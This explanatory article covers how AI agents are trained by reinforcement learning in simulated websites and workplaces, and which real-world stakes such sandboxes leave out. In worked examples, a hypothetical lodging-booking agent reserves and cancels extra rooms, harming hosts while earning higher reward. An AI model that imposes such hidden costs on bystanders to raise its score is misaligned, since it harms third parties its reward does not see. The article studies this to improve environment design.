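# Training AI agents in sandboxes without real third parties, stakes or irreversible actions

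## How agents are trained in simulated environments

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, and takes many steps to finish a job. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Most of this practice happens in a training environment, also called a simulator or sandbox, which is an isolated software copy of a workplace. The copy may stand in for an operating system, a website or a whole company. It contains only what its builders put in, so bystanders, legal consequences and irreversible losses are mostly missing. Anyone predicting how the agent will behave in its deployment context, meaning the real systems, people and rules it will work with, has to reason from scores earned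 in such copies.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories for the research institute Epoch AI. They date the current wave of training in simulated environments to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Mathematics hardly needs an environment because the model only has to write down an answer, but repairing a program or booking a room does, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next.

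### One episode

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to the score. In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built copies of eleven well-known websites for testing and training agents. Every episode in Staynb, their copy of Airbnb, starts with the same listings and prices, a fixed date, and the user already logged in. The agent receives its task in ordinary language. In one sample task, it must book a stay from 12 to 14 December at the last place in London where the user stayed that has at least 4.5 stars, and send the landlord a message mentioning the earlier visit.

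At every step the agent receives an observation, usually a picture of the page or a text outline of its buttons and fields, and responds with an action. AGI Inc's *AGI SDK*, the software kit for running agents on these sites, has commands for clicking an element, filling in a field, going to another address, writing to the user and reporting that a task is impossible. Its sample configuration stops the agent after 25 steps. When the agent signals that it has finished, a program compares the site's stored data with the data at the start and checks the difference against a list of conditions. The reward for the episode is 1 if every condition holds exactly and 0 otherwise. If the task asks for information, a language model grades the agent's answer against a rubric. A reset then restores the starting state. On Staynb, loading a special address wipes the session's changes, which makes the London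 flat available again.

Coding environments follow the same pattern. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, presented what they call the first environment for training software engineering agents. It has 2,438 tasks, each with Python code, the software needed to run it, a written request and a set of unit tests (small programs that each check one behaviour of the code). *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on an open model from the company Prime Intellect, describes how such a task runs. The agent works in a sandbox that holds a GitHub project with a known fault. It can run commands and edit files for up to 200 turns. After it submits its repair, the project's tests run, and the score depends on whether the relevant tests have gone from failing to passing. Tasks of this kind often also require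 that tests which passed before still pass.

### From rewards to a changed model

The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it resides in the model's numerical weights. A lone reward of 1 or 0 gives an algorithm little to work with, so common methods compare several attempts at the same task. In *SWE-World* (2026), a project that trains coding agents, each update draws on 32 problems with four attempts at each, or 128 episodes. The model picks its actions with some randomness, which is why four attempts from one starting state come out differently. The algorithm takes each attempt's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other three. If one attempt in four succeeds, its result is 1 − 0 = 1, and each failure gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The update then makes the actions in the successful attempt more probable and those in the failed attempts less so, with a cap on how much a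 single update can gain by moving the policy. (The project departs from usual practice in another respect: instead of running the code, a trained model predicts what the code would output and whether the tests would pass.)

If all four attempts earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Builders therefore tune task difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and builders might drop a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time.

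An end-of-episode reward also credits every action in a successful attempt equally, so training makes even clumsy and pointless actions more likely if they didn't lower the score. Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, a classification of these environments, describes scoring individual turns instead, which lets training identify one bad search query in a long episode rather than mark the whole episode as a failure. However, someone must specify what a good turn looks like, and a simple check on the final state often takes less effort and is more consistent.

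One update takes more than a hundred episodes in this set-up, and a training run takes many updates, so developers run episodes in parallel. Senghaas and colleagues used over 4,000 sandboxes at once to test the programs their model wrote, and kept more than 20,000 stored images of GitHub projects so that a fresh copy could start almost instantly. While the trainer computes an update, agents continue with new episodes under a slightly older policy. A long episode may therefore span several versions of the model, and the system discards episodes that span too many. If a sandbox crashes, the system drops its episode from the training data, because a score of 0 would penalise the model for an infrastructure fault.

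Isolating tasks at this scale costs money. Coding pipelines usually run each task in its own container, a sealed package of software that keeps attempts apart. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the containers with a lighter form of isolation, which cut disk use to about 5 percent and preparation time to about 25 percent of the usual figures. *WebHarbor* (2026), a suite of 153 copied websites, reports an average of 6.7 seconds for a reset and 4 seconds for the final check.

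### Why builders use copies

Comparing attempts only makes sense if they all start from the same state. Suppose four agents try to book a room on a live site, which can't be reset between attempts, and the first agent takes the last free room. The other three then face a different task, and the differences in reward reflect the order of arrival as much as the quality of the agents' choices.

*WebArena* (2023) tested agents on self-contained websites because CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to keep automated visitors out, and unpredictable content changes on live sites made it hard to compare systems over time. The *WebHarbor* team later found that bot detection blocked about 38 percent of the tasks in one well-known test on live websites, and that site changes had made 22 percent of another test's tasks obsolete. *Weblica* (2026) attributes instability in an earlier project that trained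 agents on the live web to timeouts and bot detection. A copy of a website also lets its builder produce rare conditions on demand. Garg and colleagues can make their copy of Uber fail to find a driver, or respond slowly, by changing a setting.

An agent that learns by trial and error will make thousands of errors, and on a live site some of them would be mistaken payments, bookings and messages. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, give this as a main reason for training on copies of sites, since a learning agent may interfere with other users or break a platform's rules. Nobody on the live site has agreed to take part in the training, and owners may object. Barber and Denain mention that Amazon has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping agent, and has blocked most AI agents from its site. Copying leaves some questions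 of consent open, since the copies borrow designs and images. Garg and colleagues rename their sites and appeal to fair use, and the *WebHarbor* team acknowledges that third parties may hold rights in what it reproduces.

Agents can also be trained on live websites. OpenWebRL, an open project, trained a small model on tasks across 704 of them. *WebHarbor* describes training the same starting model only in copies of websites, and reports an average success rate of 75.8 percent on two live-web tests, against 70.6 percent for OpenWebRL's model. The comparison covers one small model, and the 70.6 percent figure comes from OpenWebRL's own report, but it suggests that builders can train agents in copies without losing much task success. *WebHarbor* warns, however, that strong performance in its copies guarantees neither equal performance nor safe behaviour on live websites.

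### Who builds the environments, and at what price

Training environments are now sold as products, and Barber and Denain describe four groups that build them. Specialised start-ups build only environments. Companies that used to sell human-labelled data, among them Mercor, Surge and Turing, now build them too, and their main advantage is a large workforce that they can assign quickly. AI developers build their own, partly to avoid paying the sellers' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret. Software companies know the quirks of their own products and have begun to form partnerships with AI laboratories.

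Investors are still funding this work. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reports that the start-up's backers include insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The environments have also become more elaborate. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic, describes Cirrus Sleep, a pillow manufacturer invented by the company Turing, with salaries, performance reviews, workplace disputes and office gossip. Former lawyers, bankers and consultants write professional scenarios for environments like this, including a wrongful-death suit with more than 100 fictional documents.

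Prices for training environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for an ordinary website replica, and one interviewee said a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and contracts often reach six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. One estimate they quote puts the computing cost of training on a task at about $2,400, so a developer who buys a cheaper task may waste more on training than it saved. Total spending is less certain. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, while OpenAI's research computing for 2026 was projected to cost around $19 billion. Many of the interviewees sell environments, and the market is mostly private, so the price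 ranges that several of them agreed on deserve more weight than any one figure.

Coding agents can now copy websites cheaply. Chae and colleagues had one clone 149 websites, at an average of $3.60 and 83.5 minutes each. Human reviewers who sampled the results found that about 90 percent of the functions they tried worked, but that the automatic check judged task completion correctly in only 76 percent of cases. A check with that error rate would be a poor training signal, although Chae and colleagues say they can detect and repair the most common fault. The *WebHarbor* team looked at 26 sites that coding agents had built and found visual defects in 13 and broken or shallow interactions in 14. To address these problems, 57 contributors worked for about five months, and each site went through two or three rounds of review.

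### A simple lodging site

A hypothetical clone simpler than Staynb is enough to show how a reward relates to behavior. Its state consists of listings with nightly prices and calendars of free nights, a table of bookings, and the account of the user the agent acts for. The task is to book the cheapest room that sleeps two people, is in the right town and is free on the two nights the user named. The agent can search, filter, open a listing, and make or cancel a booking.

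At the end of the episode, a program checks the bookings table for a record that links the user's account to the right room on the right nights. The reward is 1 if that record exists and 0 otherwise, regardless of anything else the agent did. A reset reloads the original tables, which undoes the agent's bookings and payments. The host is only a name in the listing's record, so the booking affects no real person.

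### Training and evaluation

An evaluation runs the agent through the same kind of episode to measure its performance, often with identical software. Senghaas and colleagues, for example, use the same environment code for training and evaluation, and even run evaluations in the middle of training on the same machines. Training uses the score to update the model, while evaluation only records it.

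Evaluators also try to use tasks that the model has not practised. The *WebHarbor* team held back 30 whole websites and a fifth of the tasks on the other 123. An environment can still be useful for training after it stops being useful as a test. On the team's final test, a model acting as judge passed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, on about 95 percent of tasks, although a stricter scripted check passed it on 83 to 87 percent. The team considers the test exhausted for the strongest models, but small models still improve by practising on the sites. Published scores also go out of date quickly. Garg and colleagues reported a best score of 41 percent among the models they tested with their own agent software, and a later table from Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* lists a model at about 75 percent.

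The difference between training and evaluation matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the agent on the lodging site books two rooms, compares them, and cancels the more expensive one. If this happens in an evaluation, the observer learns how the current model behaves on such a site, and the model does not become more likely to do it again. If it happens in training, the episode earns a reward of 1, and the update makes double booking more likely whenever other attempts at the task failed. An incident in an evaluation is therefore only indirect evidence about training. It shows that the model already has a habit, but the habit may come from the text it first learned language from, from another environment, or from the way the evaluators worded the task. To trace the habit to rewards, an investigator would have to know that similar situations arose in training and that the check gave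 the behavior a high score. Outsiders rarely know either, because developers keep most of their environments private.

Evaluation records can also become training data later. Chae and colleagues train their agents by collecting episodes, keeping those that pass the check, and teaching the model to imitate them. A developer could do the same with the records of an evaluation, and the model would then be trained on whatever the agent did in those episodes, including any double bookings.

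## Checking a simulator against the place where the agent will work

A real host who took two bookings from the same agent, one of them only for comparison, would lose nights that another guest might have paid for. The lodging clone does not record that loss because its builder included no other guests and no income for the host. An absent variable is a feature of the deployment context that a simulator does not represent at all. Since an environment's tasks include only what the builder put in, the check has to start from the place where the agent will work.

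### Four questions

One way to check a simulator is to list what an ordinary task involves when a competent person does it in the deployment context. The list includes everyone the work affects: the user, the people on the other side of each transaction, anyone who receives a message, and anyone who loses an option because the agent took it. Everyone except the user and the agent's developer is a third party, and third parties with no part in the task are bystanders. The list also includes the rules that apply, whether they come from a statute, a contract, a platform's terms, an employer's policy or the user's own instructions. Finally, it includes any effects that will remain a week later, such as a payment or a message in someone's inbox.

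Put four questions to each entry on the list:

1. Does the simulator have a variable for it?
2. Can the agent change that variable?
3. Does the change reach the agent or the reward?
4. Does the change survive the reset?

The questions follow the usual mathematical description of an environment. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its possible states, the agent's possible actions, a transition function that gives the next state after each action, an observation function that gives what the agent sees, and a reward function that gives a number. Let x be one entry on the list, say the host's lost income. The simulator has a variable for x if x is part of the state. The agent can change x if some action alters it through the transition function. The change reaches the agent if later observations depend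 on x, and it reaches the reward if the reward function depends on x. The change survives the reset if the starting state of the next episode depends on it.

Suppose two policies behave identically except that one damages x. If neither the observations nor the rewards ever depend on x, both policies receive the same observations and have the same expected reward, so training cannot favor the harmless one. If the agent can observe x but the reward does not depend on it, the agent can take x into account, but training will encourage this only where it helps with something that does earn reward.

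A reviewer can find the answers in the environment's database layout, list of actions, scoring rule and reset procedure, and can also try things by hand. Garg and colleagues give each cloned site a page that shows every difference between its current data and its starting data, so a reviewer can book a second room and see what the site recorded. Running the task with and without the extra booking shows whether the reward changes.

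A simulator can leave out parts of the agent's real working environment without being faulty. For *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research project, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues built 100 small web pages solely to train agents to use date pickers, which doesn't require simulated bystanders. Such omissions matter when someone uses a score to infer how the agent will treat people.

### The lodging site, item by item

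The task on the simple lodging clone was to book the cheapest suitable room for two nights. For a real booking, the list would include at least these entries.

| Entry | Variable in the clone? | Can the agent change it? | Does the change reach the agent or the reward? | Does it survive the reset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's free nights | Yes, in a calendar | Yes, by booking or cancelling | The agent only | No |
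| Host's income and plans | No | – | – | – |
| Other guests | No, apart from nights already taken | No | – | – |
| Platform's terms | Only limits that the software enforces | No | – | – |
| Cancellation fee | No | – | – | – |
| Message to the host | No | – | – | – |

The calendar is the only part of the clone that a host would care about. When an agent books two rooms, the clone marks those nights as unavailable on both calendars, and cancelling one booking makes its nights available again. By then, a real host might have turned down another request or hired a cleaner, and a real guest searching before the cancellation would have found the room unavailable. Nobody else searches on the clone, and the only sign of other guests is the nights that were unavailable from the start.

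The platform's terms are harder to represent. The clone's software can enforce a rule against selling the same night twice. But if the terms forbid automated bookings, or bookings that a guest does not intend to keep, the software would still accept them. To represent such a rule, a builder would need to add a variable that changes when the rule is broken, such as the standing of the user's account.

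Cancelling is free on the clone because it only removes a record. A realistic fee would need a policy for each listing, a cancellation date and a balance to charge, which is a lot to build for a rule that a traveller reads in one line. Messages don't reach anyone either. On Staynb, the Airbnb copy, the agent can write to the London landlord, but the message is only saved in the browser's storage, where a scoring program can check it. Unless a scoring condition covers the wording, a rude or false message gets the same score as a polite one. Clearing the site's data also deletes the message.

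EchoStay, the lodging marketplace among Pandya and colleagues' environments, has many more variables than either. Its 23 database tables hold about 3,700 listings, 5,400 bookings, 5,300 reviews and 6,100 users, and the listings, hosts and reviews come from a public dataset on short-term rentals. A booking passes through search, availability and payment. Hosts and other guests have records, but Pandya and colleagues keep the starting data and the calendar fixed. With more data, the answer to whether a variable exists becomes "yes" in several cases, but the people in the data still can't respond.

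### Absent variables and unscored ones

A variable can also be present in a simulator without affecting the reward, as in EchoStay. At the end of an episode, a program lists every difference between the database before and after. A language model receives that list and the change the task required, and decides whether the list includes that change. Its instructions allow extra changes. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent that stars an email while marking it as read. Under the same instructions, an agent that booked a second room along with the right one should also pass, with no penalty for the second booking, even though it would appear in the list.

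This takes far less work to fix than something the simulator doesn't record. The builder can add a condition that no other booking exists, and can apply it to old episodes if someone saved their lists of changes. An evaluator who suspects double booking can already search those lists. The simulator has no record of the host's lost income, so to score it a builder must first create a variable, decide which actions change it, and revisit every task that involves a host.

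Tolerant scoring makes sense because agents reach the same goal by different routes and leave harmless traces on the way. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long office and household tasks on a computer, audits its scoring for cases where a rigid check would penalise a harmless difference in formatting. Other builders accept that risk. tau-bench, by Yao and colleagues (2024), puts an agent behind the service desk of a shop or an airline and compares the final database with the one that a correct solution leaves. AppWorld, by Trivedi and colleagues (2024), places an agent among everyday apps and tests for unwanted side effects as well as the required result. Builders can therefore score side effects, as long as someone decides which ones are harmless.

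Even a complete comparison of final states can miss something the agent did and then undid. On the simple lodging clone, cancelling a booking deletes it, so an agent that books two rooms and cancels one leaves the same data as an agent that books only one. The final state doesn't show that the cancelled room was unavailable in the meantime. Keeping cancelled bookings and labelling them as cancelled would preserve the evidence, as would logging every action.

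Scoring each step does not solve the problem either. When Pandya and colleagues moved from imitation to reinforcement learning, they added a reward for every turn. A model gives the reward if the action took effect and the next turn builds on it, and gives nothing for repeats, errors or aimless scrolling. A needless booking that leads on to a comparison would seem to earn the reward, because the test is progress. *OSWorld 2.0* instead audits safety-sensitive conduct in reports separate from the completion score.

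### What published environments represent

The comparison below covers eight environments. REAL, Echoverse, OSWorld 2.0, AppWorld and tau-bench have come up already. TheAgentCompany, by Xu and colleagues (2024), imitates a software company. *EnterpriseBench CoreCraft*, by Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), describes an environment built by the data company Surge AI that imitates the support desk of an invented seller of computer parts. Enterprise Atlas is a commercial product outlined on Scale AI's sales page, *RL Environments*. "Not stated" means that the description used for that row doesn't cover the point. The rows for AppWorld, TheAgentCompany and tau-bench rest on brief summaries, so a missing detail there is weak evidence that the environment lacks it.

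| Environment | People | Money | Rules | Persistence | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL, by Garg and colleagues | Hosts and contacts in fixed data | Simulated checkouts and fares | Site logic; log-ins and CAPTCHAs removed; platform terms not stated | Within a session; a reset address wipes it | Preset conditions on stored changes; a model grades answers |
| AppWorld | About 100 fictitious users | A simulated payment app | Not stated | Not stated | Tests on the final state, including unwanted changes |
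| TheAgentCompany | Simulated coworkers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Checkpoints with partial credit |
| tau-bench | A simulated customer | Payments and refunds as records | A written company policy | Not stated | Final database against a goal state |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | A simulated user who can answer questions; scripted emails and chat | A banking site, expense claims | Constraints within each task; legal duties not stated | Earlier messages and submissions at the start; later effects not stated | About 27 checkpoints per task; separate safety reports |
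| CoreCraft, by Mehta and colleagues | Simulated customers and their records | Orders, returns, refunds | Company policies, warranties, service agreements | One episode | Share of written criteria that the final response meets |
| Enterprise Atlas, by Scale AI | A real firm's history with 51 employees, anonymised | Finance tasks; handling of payments not stated | Compliance tasks; enforcement not stated | Records from 2023 to 2026; resets not stated | Not stated for the company environments |
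| Echoverse, by Pandya and colleagues | Users, hosts and message recipients as records | Balances, transfers, payments | Permissions, authorisations, audit trails | A separate database copy per task | Required change must be present; extra changes allowed |

The people in these environments are mostly those the agent must deal with to do its task, such as a customer or a colleague. (This leaves aside how closely a language model playing such a role resembles a person.) Other people appear as records. No description in the table mentions a bystander with interests of their own. Money appears often, as a number in a database. The rules come from an employer or the software, and none of those listed could be enforced by an outsider against the agent's user or developer.

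As the persistence column shows, OSWorld 2.0 and Enterprise Atlas give the agent a history to work with, in the form of old messages, earlier submissions or three years of company records. But none of the eight descriptions mentions an agent dealing with the consequences of what it did in an earlier episode. A real company's history doesn't show this either, because it records how people responded to one another, not how they would have responded to this agent.

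Agents perform worse when tasks include more of the surrounding world, but it is unclear how much of the drop comes from people and events. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scored 83.5 percent on a cleaned-up version of the first OSWorld and completed 20.6 percent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. OSWorld 2.0 reports that agents missed information that arrived during the task and guessed when they could have asked the user. But the new tasks also take a person about 48 times as long as the old ones, and length alone would account for many of the failures.

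### Why the same things go missing

Training compares attempts from identical starting states, so a second guest who booked rooms at random would spoil the comparison. The date is also fixed, so free cancellation periods never run out. A deterministic simulator can still include the actions of other people. *OSWorld 2.0* sends emails and chat messages into some tasks while the agent is working, at controlled points, and the events are the same on every attempt. The obstacle then becomes the work of writing each event.

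Every added variable can also break. On EchoStay, a faulty control for the number of guests silently broke booking tasks, and repairing it raised the share of those bookings that an agent could complete at all from 48 to 78 percent. Pandya and colleagues judge an environment only by the workflows it should teach, so they don't count a missing feature as a defect if none of those workflows uses it. Mehta and colleagues follow a similar principle in CoreCraft, where every entity, tool and data source exists to support varied and difficult tasks. Bystanders are by definition people the task does not need, so they are among the first things that designers following this principle would leave out.

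Builders have measured evidence that some kinds of realism are worth paying for. Pandya and colleagues trained one model in shallow copies and another in deep ones, in which an early choice limits what the agent can do later, and tested both on two live websites. On Allrecipes, success fell from 80 to 75 percent after shallow training and rose to 85 percent after deep training. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it stayed at 48 percent after shallow training and rose to 65 percent after deep training. These figures are rough, as Pandya and colleagues acknowledge, because each site had only a few dozen tasks. They also measure only task success, which a simulated neighbour who complains about late arrivals might not raise at all. Li and colleagues find that the field has established ways of checking whether an environment is correct, but that research on measuring its fidelity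 to the real setting lags behind, so a builder who adds a bystander has little evidence of its value to show a buyer.

Easy resets also limit which consequences a simulator can include. A reset works when every consequence of the agent's actions sits in a store that a program can copy and discard. Pandya and colleagues, for example, give each attempt its own copy of the database and throw away a corrupted one. A real host's memory of a rude message can't be copied and discarded this way. Builders can imitate a loss by lowering a number, but the reset restores that number before the next episode.

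A small group of trained annotators produced about 90 percent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, drawing on online discussions, tutorials and their own jobs. The team also interviewed practitioners and sent out questionnaires that asked people to describe a task, supply the files and specify the result they wanted. All these sources describe the work from the point of view of the person who wants it done. The audits take the same point of view. They check for agents that earn credit without satisfying the user's request, for instance by submitting a driving route when the user wanted a walking one, and for correct solutions that score too low. An agent that satisfies the user but harms a stranger falls into neither category. CoreCraft's experts write criteria for whether the agent applied business rules and policies correctly, which represent the employer's interests, but nobody is assigned to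 represent people outside the company.

Finally, the reward comes when the episode ends, so it misses the many effects that come later. CoreCraft keeps its orders, tickets and stock for only one episode. An episode ends before a customer disputes a refund a month later or a host leaves a bad review after the stay. Builders could keep simulated time running after the agent stops and score the later events, but they would have to decide what those events are, with little data on how people react to agents.

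### Legal consequences

Legal consequences take months to unfold and fall on people and companies, so an episode of a few hundred steps cannot include them. Amazon's suit against Perplexity is an example. Perplexity sells Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop on a user's behalf. The agent takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. According to the appeals court's opinion, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that the company's AI products were not allowed to use its store, and repeated this after the release. The dispute centres on Perplexity's decision not to have the browser identify itself as under an agent's control. That signal would have let Amazon block it.

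Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. According to the law firm Jones Day's commentary *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

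On 4 August 2026 that court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out the injunction. The federal statute punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned for the panel that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" the store, because the agent is a tool and not a person, and Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may legally enter online platforms. In September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep the agent out. The suit remains open, since the panel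 ruled only on the injunction and returned the case to the district court.

Omnizon, the copy of Amazon that Garg and colleagues built, does badly on the four questions for this dispute. It has no shop owner who wants to keep agents out. The user is already logged in, and Garg and colleagues removed CAPTCHAs so that agents could work without interruption. CAPTCHAs are one of the few ways an agent can see that a site owner objects to it. Omnizon also leaves out Amazon's costs. The district judge accepted that Amazon employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, at a cost well above the $5,000 loss that the federal statute requires.

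Someone building a simulator that includes the law would also have trouble choosing the penalty. In March a court had forbidden Comet's agent to shop on Amazon, but by August the order was no longer in force. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that companies may now rely more on their terms of service than on anti-hacking law, which would make the contract a user accepts the rule that matters. Amazon refused to allow the agent throughout this period, and a simulator could include such a refusal without predicting how a court would treat it.

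In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, held the airline liable for what its website chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family, and the chatbot said he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. It argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, so the case is an example of liability more than a general rule. The chatbot only answered questions, whereas an agent could also have sold the ticket.

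CoreCraft is closer to this case than a cloned shop is to Amazon's, because its tasks include deciding whether a customer qualifies for a refund. The environment contains the policy, and a criterion can check whether the agent stated it correctly. The training reward is the fraction of criteria that the response meets. If a task has ten criteria, a false statement about the refund lowers the reward by 0.1, as does a formatting mistake in the reply. No variable represents the money that the customer spent because of the answer or the company's liability for it.

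## What a reward earned in a simulator can show

Training in CoreCraft can discourage a false statement about a refund, but the money the customer then loses can't affect that training. With a little notation, we can work out how training treats each kind of harm.

### The modelled part and the absent part

We can split the state of the real world into two parts, x and z. Here x no longer means a single entry on a reviewer's list, but everything the simulator models. On the lodging clone, that includes the listings, calendars, bookings and the user's account. The other part, z, is everything the simulator leaves out, such as the host's income, other guests' plans and the platform's terms. An agent's actions can change both parts in the real world, but only x in the simulator. The scoring program can read only x.

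As with a single variable, two policies that change x in the same ways with the same probabilities earn the same average reward, even if they would affect z differently in the real world. Running more episodes doesn't help tell them apart, because their rewards follow the same distribution. Suppose one agent searches the lodging site once and books the right room, while another reloads the search page 400 times before making the same booking. A search writes nothing to the clone's tables, so both agents leave the same data and earn a reward of 1. On a real site, the extra requests would use the owner's servers and might slow the page for other guests.

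Stricter scoring helps only with x. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a system for building agent tests, counts a task as done only if the agent has made the required lasting changes and preserved the relevant existing state. That condition would catch an agent that deletes somebody else's booking. But it covers only the combined state of the tools in the environment, so it would still leave out a host's income.

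The same argument applies to what training does to the policy. In one standard form of the update, the algorithm multiplies each behaviour's probability by exp(η × advantage) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The advantage is the behaviour's average reward minus the average over everything the policy currently does, and η is the step size. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) gives this formula for policy mirror descent, a family of methods that improve a policy in steps while limiting how far each step moves it. For any two behaviours, one update multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by

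exp(η × (r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are their average rewards. If the rewards are equal, the factor is 1 and the ratio stays where it was. A model that came to training with a habit of reloading pages would leave training with the same habit relative to equally successful alternatives, apart from random drift.

If some behaviours harm z and also do better on x, training makes them more common. For a small step, the average harm changes by roughly η times the covariance between reward and harm across the agent's current behaviours. The covariance is positive when the behaviours that earn more also do more harm, but it can also be negative. For example, an agent that reads each listing carefully might both pick the right room more often and make fewer needless reservations, and training would then make this considerate behaviour more common. By this argument, the effect of training on how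 agents treat outsiders depends on which behaviours happen to go along with success in the simulator, so training there won't always make agents worse towards outsiders.

### Six reservations for one stay

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the lodging clone shows the full price, with fees, only after the agent reserves a room. Policy A compares the listings, books one room and gets the right one 90 percent of the time. Policy B reserves six likely rooms, compares their full prices and cancels five, and it ends up with the right room 96 percent of the time. The clone deletes cancelled bookings and the check tests only whether the right room is booked, so B's average reward is 0.96 and A's is 0.90. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward consequentialist if it depends on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it, as this one does.

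Suppose B starts as 1 percent of the agent's behaviour and A as the other 99 percent, with a step size of 1. The ratio of B to A starts at 1/99, and each update multiplies it by exp(0.06), or about 1.062. For B to reach 99 percent, the ratio must rise to 99, growing by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. This takes ln(9,801) / 0.06 = 9.19 / 0.06, or about 153 updates. B overtakes A about halfway, after 77 updates. Starting B at 0.1 percent raises the total only to about 192 updates.

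Suppose a successful booking is worth $50 to the user, and each cancellation costs a host $15 because others couldn't book the room in the meantime.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in the clone | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Cancellations per task | 0 | 5 |
| Value to the user | $45 | $48 |
| Cost to hosts | $0 | $75 |
| Net value | $45 | −$27 |

B gains the user $3 more than A but imposes five cancellations on hosts, so the two policies break even when a cancellation costs a host $3 / 5 = $0.60. If hosts rebook instantly and lose less than that, B is the better policy. If they lose more, training replaces the better policy with the worse one. This comparison gives equal weight to the user's dollars and the hosts' dollars. Someone who thinks an agent may not impose any costs on strangers would reject B however little a cancellation costs. The real cost depends on how hosts run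 their business, which can't be learned by running more episodes on the clone.

The figure of 153 belongs to an idealised update that uses exact average rewards. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyse how closely practical algorithms approximate it. They show that stylised forms of several common algorithms, including the methods used to train the Kimi language models, repeatedly raise the expected reward while penalising movement away from a recent version of the policy. They also construct an example in which a simpler method, REINFORCE, performs badly. The starting model finds the best response at least one time in six, but REINFORCE first drives that response's probability almost to zero, even though the average reward keeps rising, and then needs an exponentially large number of steps to recover it. If the agent had a third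 behaviour to choose from, training with REINFORCE could therefore make B less likely for a long time before the agent came to favour it.

Even with only A and B, plain gradient ascent with the same step size needs about 1,800 updates, because it moves slowly while either behaviour is rare. A rare behaviour may also disappear by chance before its small advantage has any effect. With 128 episodes per update, as in *SWE-World*, a behaviour with a 1 percent share appears about once per update.

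An evaluator could reasonably report that A and B perform about equally well, despite the gap of six percentage points between them. A gap that size exceeds two standard errors only after about 140 episodes of each policy. REAL, the test that includes the Airbnb copy, has 112 tasks, so running each policy once through a test of that size would put the gap at about 1.8 standard errors. Training uses many more episodes, so a difference too small for a test to confirm can still affect what the agent learns.

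### The reward as evidence of what its designer wants

An agent could in principle treat its reward as a clue to what its designer wants instead of a definition of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea. In its example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt and writes a reward that works there. The robot later meets lava, which Alice never considered, and if it takes the reward literally it may drive straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a reward with a penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps. The fact that she left the penalty out is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

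They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour, by the designer's own lights, in the training environment. Let M be that environment, w the weights that describe what the designer truly values, and v the weights of the reward she actually wrote, known as the proxy reward. Let φ(v) be the average totals of each feature, such as steps taken or cells of grass crossed, when an agent pursues v in M. Then the probability that she writes v is

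P(v | w, M) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w).

Here w·φ(v) is how good the resulting behaviour is by her true values, and β is how good she is at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward she might have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. By Bayes' rule, an agent that sees v should update its beliefs about her true values as follows:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w).

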